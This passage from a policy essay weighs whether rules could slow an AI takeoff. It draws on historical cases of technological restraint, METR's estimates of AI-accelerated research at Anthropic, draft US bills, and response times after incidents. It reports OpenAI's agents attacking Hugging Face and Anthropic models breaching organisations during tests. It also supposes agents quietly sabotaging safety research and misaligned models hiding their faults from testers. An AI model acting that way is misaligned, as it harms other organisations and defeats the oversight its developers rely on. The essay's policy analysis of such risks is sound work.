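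Grace considers human genetic manipulation a notable example of restraint because countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. But the incentive was weak. Parents who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually avoid it by having their embryos tested, and doctors already had a simple way to prevent infection from a father with HIV. Editing could also introduce unintended changes that would last for generations. Most doctors would have hesitated even without a law, so it is doubtful that this is the kind of temptation Korzekwa has in mind.

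Restricting one use of a technology is much easier than restricting the technology itself. Rules against heritable gene editing hardly slowed the development of CRISPR, the tool used to do it. Scientists went on using CRISPR in laboratories and to make non-heritable changes in patients, and regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, in 2023.

### What AI shares with these cases

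The table compares the six technologies with frontier AI on features that could make a restriction easier or harder to keep. The entries are judgements, and some changed over time.

| Technology | Visible equipment | Suppliers | Military value | Payoff to a defector | Speeds its own development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Large plants | Few | Indirect, through fuel and expertise | Low | No |
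| Supersonic airliners | Aircraft that everyone below can hear | Few | High for military jets, which the ban exempts | Low | No |
| Modified crops | Open fields and seeds that inspectors can test | Few | None | Modest | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Ordinary laboratories | Dozens of laboratories at first | Some | High, in scientific credit | Somewhat, as a research tool |
| Encryption | None | Anyone who could program | High | High | No |
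| Edited babies | Ordinary clinics | Many | Little | Low | No |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres, but hidden software | Few leaders, many followers | High | High | Yes |

The three long delays all involved few suppliers, equipment that is hard to hide, and companies with little to gain from breaking the rules. An airline can't hide a sonic boom, and a utility can't easily sell electricity from an unlicensed reactor. Encryption had none of these features, and people got around its controls from the start. Edited babies are the exception, because the equipment is easy to hide and many people have the skills, yet people have mostly refrained. That suggests that what a violator stands to gain matters more than how visible the violation is, though six hand-picked cases can't establish this.

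AI depends on large construction projects, as nuclear power does, and on software that can easily be copied across borders, as encryption does. If regulation lengthened data centre construction as much as American nuclear construction lengthened after Three Mile Island, a project like Meta's Hyperion would take nine to 11 years instead of the expected four to five. But a better training method could leave the country as easily as the encryption program PGP did. PGP's source code was printed as a book so that it could be exported legally, which wouldn't be necessary for a training method.

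Countries sometimes restrain a technology even when it has great economic value. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts' case study of nuclear power, estimates that some countries accept losses of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, to do without it. The estimates depend on how cheaply those countries could build nuclear power, but they are still evidence against the idea that rivalry or profit always overcomes restraint.

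However, a commenter on the forum post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that AI's economic benefits are much easier to obtain than those of nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy a system within a year and probably break even a few years later. This would make it harder for politicians to support strict rules. The short timeline also makes AI less vulnerable to rule changes during development, the kind of regulation that hurt nuclear power most. If regulators change a rule once a year, a reactor that takes five years to build faces about five changes, any of which may force its builders to redo finished work. A three-month training run has only a one-in-four chance of facing a change, and the developer can adjust before the next run.

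The rules in the long-delay cases also largely did not restrict the armed forces. The American military kept flying supersonic jets after 1973, and the navy kept building reactors for submarines while utilities stopped ordering them. If governments exempted military AI in the same way, commercial AI might slow while a government programme moved fast, and the best military system could set the pace of capability takeoff.

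The long delays also affected the use of technologies more than knowledge of how to make them. Engineers already knew how to build reactors and supersonic airliners, and seed companies already had the seeds. The rules limited how many people built, flew or planted them. Release rules and licensing would do much the same in AI, so history is better evidence that rules can lengthen an impact takeoff than that they can lengthen a capability takeoff. The closest precedent for pausing research itself is the recombinant DNA moratorium, which lasted only seven months, but even a pause that short could hold back a great deal of progress in a fast takeoff.

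None of the six technologies did much to speed up its own development. A country that kept building reactors while others stopped got more reactors, but those reactors did not design better ones. Defectors could also do little to undo what others had achieved by holding back. After He Jiankui broke the rules, nearly every other clinic in the world kept following them. But if one AI developer broke a pause and its systems improved themselves quickly enough, everyone else's restraint might soon stop mattering.

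## Whether rules would come in time for regulators and courts to use the delay

Regulators had years to write and revise the rules that slowed nuclear power and supersonic flight, but they may have much less time with AI. A delay of a few months helps regulators and courts only if they can finish something in those months that would otherwise have come too late. Whether they can depends on how close AI companies are to automating their own research and how fast governments can act.

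### How far AI companies have automated their research

Most of what outsiders know about this comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

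The estimate rests partly on an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the effects of the causes add up, Anthropic would be advancing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

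Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR understood that AI could not yet make very important contributions to training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish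 said that publishing the evidence the company had removed might give other companies a road map for going faster.

The volume of code written, a cruder measure, also suggests a large effect. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

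Several forecasts put the full automation of AI research in 2027 or 2028. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI leads and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027, which fits Lifland and colleagues' forecast. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, gave the end of 2028 as his median.

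These dates are close together partly because the forecasters share data and methods. Lifland and Kokotajlo work in the same group, and OpenAI's date is a company goal. People who, like Fist and colleagues, doubt that automation will speed up research much have less reason to expect a takeoff soon after research is automated. But some recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

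### What Congress was considering in December 2026

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, but its members had drafted three serious bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards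 and Innovation could limit how fast a company's models improved, or the inputs it used to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and contains no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations, and neither directly limits the pace of development.

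The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months after that. If President Trump had signed the draft on 4 December 2026, those measures would have begun in June 2028, after all the forecast dates above except Kokotajlo's. At double the old pace, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

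Trump may well veto such a law, since he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans to pass one. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

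Congress could conceivably pass AI rules over Trump's veto. Some Republicans support slowing AI down, and Congress overrode his veto of the annual defence bill at the end of his first term. Supporters of AI rules could attach them to a similar bill that few members want to lose. If they had to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029, the 18-month lead time would run until at least July 2030.

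AP also found no consensus among the Democrats on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes an earlier draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June. Obernolte led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised version.

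The White House has moved faster, but its measures are weaker. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, about three months after their chief executives signed the voluntary accord with Trump. Auditors could supply the information regulators would need for a pacing rule, but the deadline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

### How long laws take to start

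The AI laws that states have already enacted give a better idea of typical lead times. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, six months after the legislature passed it, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, but only from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

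The European Union has taken longer. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. A new law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The lag has grown from two years to more than three for most high-risk systems.

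A company can publish a safety framework quickly because it writes the document itself. Audits and government tests take longer because someone has to write the standards and train people to apply them. The rules most likely to slow research are those that require such audits and tests. A legislature could shorten the wait by funding evaluators before passing the law that needs them. For example, the draft Trahan and Obernolte published in June would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

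### The response to the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives one set of actual response times. The early dates in the table come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and two Axios articles, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) and *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). The date of METR's investigation comes from its *Featured Research* page.

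| Date | Days since the attack began | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them |
| 18 August | 38 | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | 46 | METR published its investigation |
| By 11 September | 62 | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry |
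| 29 September | 80 | Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary accord |
| 19 November | 131 | Three members of Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act |
| 4 December | 146 | The SAFE and MONITOR bills were public, but not law |

Two months after the attack, OpenAI had contained its agents and outsiders had investigated, but the government had imposed no new rule. Nearly five months after the attack, Congress had draft bills in response. If Trump signed one of them a year after the attack, and it had the same lead time as the SAFE draft, most of its measures would take effect two and a half years after the attack. Meanwhile, The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

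The attack was also relatively easy to notice, because the agents broke into another company, which told the public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, about three months earlier, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). An agent that quietly sabotaged safety research inside its own company might escape notice even longer.

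Congress can move much faster after a severe shock. It passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, and President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials had proposed many of its provisions in earlier years. An AI disaster might also speed up bills that members have already drafted, so the work on SAFE and MONITOR could be useful even if neither passes in 2027. But laws passed in fear are the kind of crude laws that Fist and colleagues want to prevent.

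### Agencies and courts

Even after a law passes, an agency usually needs a long time to write detailed rules under it. It has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and be ready to defend the final rule in court. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, and that the fastest took about a year.

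Agencies can act faster in emergencies and on national security. The rule on renting chips abroad was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. The shutdown of Anthropic's leading models in June lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. So officials can stop a model quickly under existing law, at least once they know it exists.

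Lawsuits are mostly slower. Federal civil cases that go to trial typically take almost three years to get there, according to court statistics, though many cases end sooner. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her teenage son. Seven months later a judge let most of the case go ahead, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, almost two years after the son's death.

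A judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within a day, but the order normally lasts at most 14 days. The person asking for it has to show that serious harm is imminent, which would be hard for a model that only its developer has seen. The threat of liability can influence a company long before any judgment, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. That incentive is weaker if the company thinks takeoff will be over before any case reaches trial.

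### What two months, five months or a year would allow

The estimated delays from waiting periods and compute caps are roughly two months, five months or a year. The next table shows the shortest of these delays that would give officials enough time for each kind of response, if they started on the first day.

| Response | Time it took or would take | Shortest delay that covers it |
|---|---|---|
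| OpenAI traces and contains its own agents | 9 days | Two months |
| Temporary restraining order | Days | Two months |
| METR investigates the Hugging Face attack | About 5 weeks after OpenAI identified its agents | Two months |
| METR assesses research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Five months |
| State law like California's, after signature | 3 months | Five months |
| First major ruling in a case like Garcia's | 7 months | One year |
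| Federal rule, fastest in the 2009 study | About a year | One year, barely |
| State law like New York's, after signature | Just over a year | None |
| Main measures of the SAFE AI Act, after signature | 18 months | None |
| Federal civil case that goes to trial | Almost 3 years | None |
| Federal rule, average in the 2009 study | About 4 years | None |

A short delay mostly helps the people who can already act quickly, such as developers, outside investigators and officials with emergency powers. But the table is too pessimistic in one respect. Officials might get some warning before the delay begins, and the two periods add up. If W is the time from the first clear warning until a response would be too late, and D is the extra delay, then a response that takes time L is fast enough when

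$$L \le W + D$$

For example, with six months of warning and a one-year delay, the SAFE AI Act's main measures would start just in time if the president signed the law on the day of the warning.

A president would have to sign a law with an 18-month lead time at least 18 months before AI research is automated for it to be fully in force by then.

| Full automation without any delay | No delay | Two months | Five months | One year |
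|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | June 2027 |
| March 2028 | September 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| End of 2028 | June 2027 | August 2027 | November 2027 | June 2028 |

On the earliest forecast, the deadline had already passed by December 2026 unless something delayed automation by a year. On Kokotajlo's forecast, Congress had about seven months left even without a delay. A law that missed the deadline would still be of some use, since takeoff continues after research is automated, but it would arrive when AI was advancing fastest.

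These dates assume that something else provides the delay. The rules that might provide it mostly aren't in force, and in the SAFE draft the power to limit the pace of development appears to be among the measures that don't take effect for 18 months. Anthropic's voluntary wait is in force, but it would gain only about 14 days. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic has also held up the general release of new frontier models. That gives the public more time with existing models but doesn't stop research.

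The advocacy group Irreplaceable is campaigning for a halt to all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that the halt would give Congress time to write good legislation. If companies won't stop voluntarily, Congress or the president would have to impose the halt, which faces the same political obstacles as the legislation. But a short order to stop would be quicker to write, and it could take effect at once because it wouldn't need new standards.

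The delay also has to be long enough for safety research. Kokotajlo thinks a few months are far too short and more than a year is probably necessary. A capable but misaligned model might hide its faults until it no longer had to, so developers couldn't rely on testing and repair as they do with ordinary software. He also expects that developers will have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence. If he is right, a five-month delay might let regulators adopt a rule but wouldn't give researchers time to learn what the rule should require.

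### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can avoid much of this lag by passing a rule before they need it that takes effect only when AI reaches a preset level. Companies and auditors would have time to prepare, and nobody would have to win a vote during takeoff. If AI never reaches that level, the rule imposes little burden. Fist and colleagues, who favour such thresholds, warn that their approach would be impossible to carry out without preparation now.

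Deciding what to measure is difficult, and computing power is the easiest quantity to define. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require tests for any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, starting within 90 days of the law's passage. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature too. This would prevent an official from weakening the threshold alone, but supporters would have to win approval again each time better software made the number obsolete.

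A trigger based on the speed of AI research would be closer to the danger, but much harder to apply. In the public version of its August risk report, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

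If a law had applied at a speedup of two, Anthropic could have argued that it was just below the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the company's test index would have triggered the law, but METR's estimate of 1.4, which included other companies' models, would not have. A court would have to choose between methods that experts dispute, using evidence the company considers secret.

The answer could also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed, which is almost as long as the whole delay Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period. Self-reporting isn't a good substitute. In May, METR (2026)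 had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

Legislators could make the exact figure matter less by tightening the restriction gradually as the speedup increases. If the waiting period for a new model rose steadily from 30 days at a speedup of 1.5 to 90 days at 2.5, an error of 0.1 in the measurement would change the wait by only six days. Legislators could also require the developer to prove that it was below the threshold, so that secrecy would hurt its case. A fixed waiting period would not require the measurement.

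Other triggers depend on harm. Under the bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and a federal judge could then suspend the model. That is fast enough for any of the delays discussed here. But the bill would probably not have affected Anthropic's July models, since even METR considered the risk of catastrophe low. A trigger based on imminent harm is better suited to stopping one dangerous model than to slowing a takeoff.

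Many people would rather give officials broad emergency powers than try to define every danger in advance. The FRONTIER Act relies more on such powers than Anthropic's bill does. In comments that appear in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock, who prefers the FRONTIER Act, concedes that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse the act's shutdown power. The worry is plausible, since the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. A preset trigger leaves less room for favouritism but misses dangers that nobody thought to define.

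Politicians can also remove a trigger just before it matters. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have started. Companies have the strongest reason to lobby against a rule when it is about to cost them money, and an AI pacing rule would cost them the most just as automated research became most valuable.

An American statute is harder to undo than this suggests, because repealing it takes the same votes as passing it. The Senate rules and the presidential veto that now obstruct the SAFE AI Act would make it hard to repeal once it became law. A president could still decline to enforce it. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app, with a deadline of 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, but Trump postponed enforcement throughout 2025.

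A rule is safer from this if someone other than the president can enforce it. None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, so states could adopt their own triggers, and their attorneys general could take developers to court. Anthropic's bill, however, would override some state laws, including California's.
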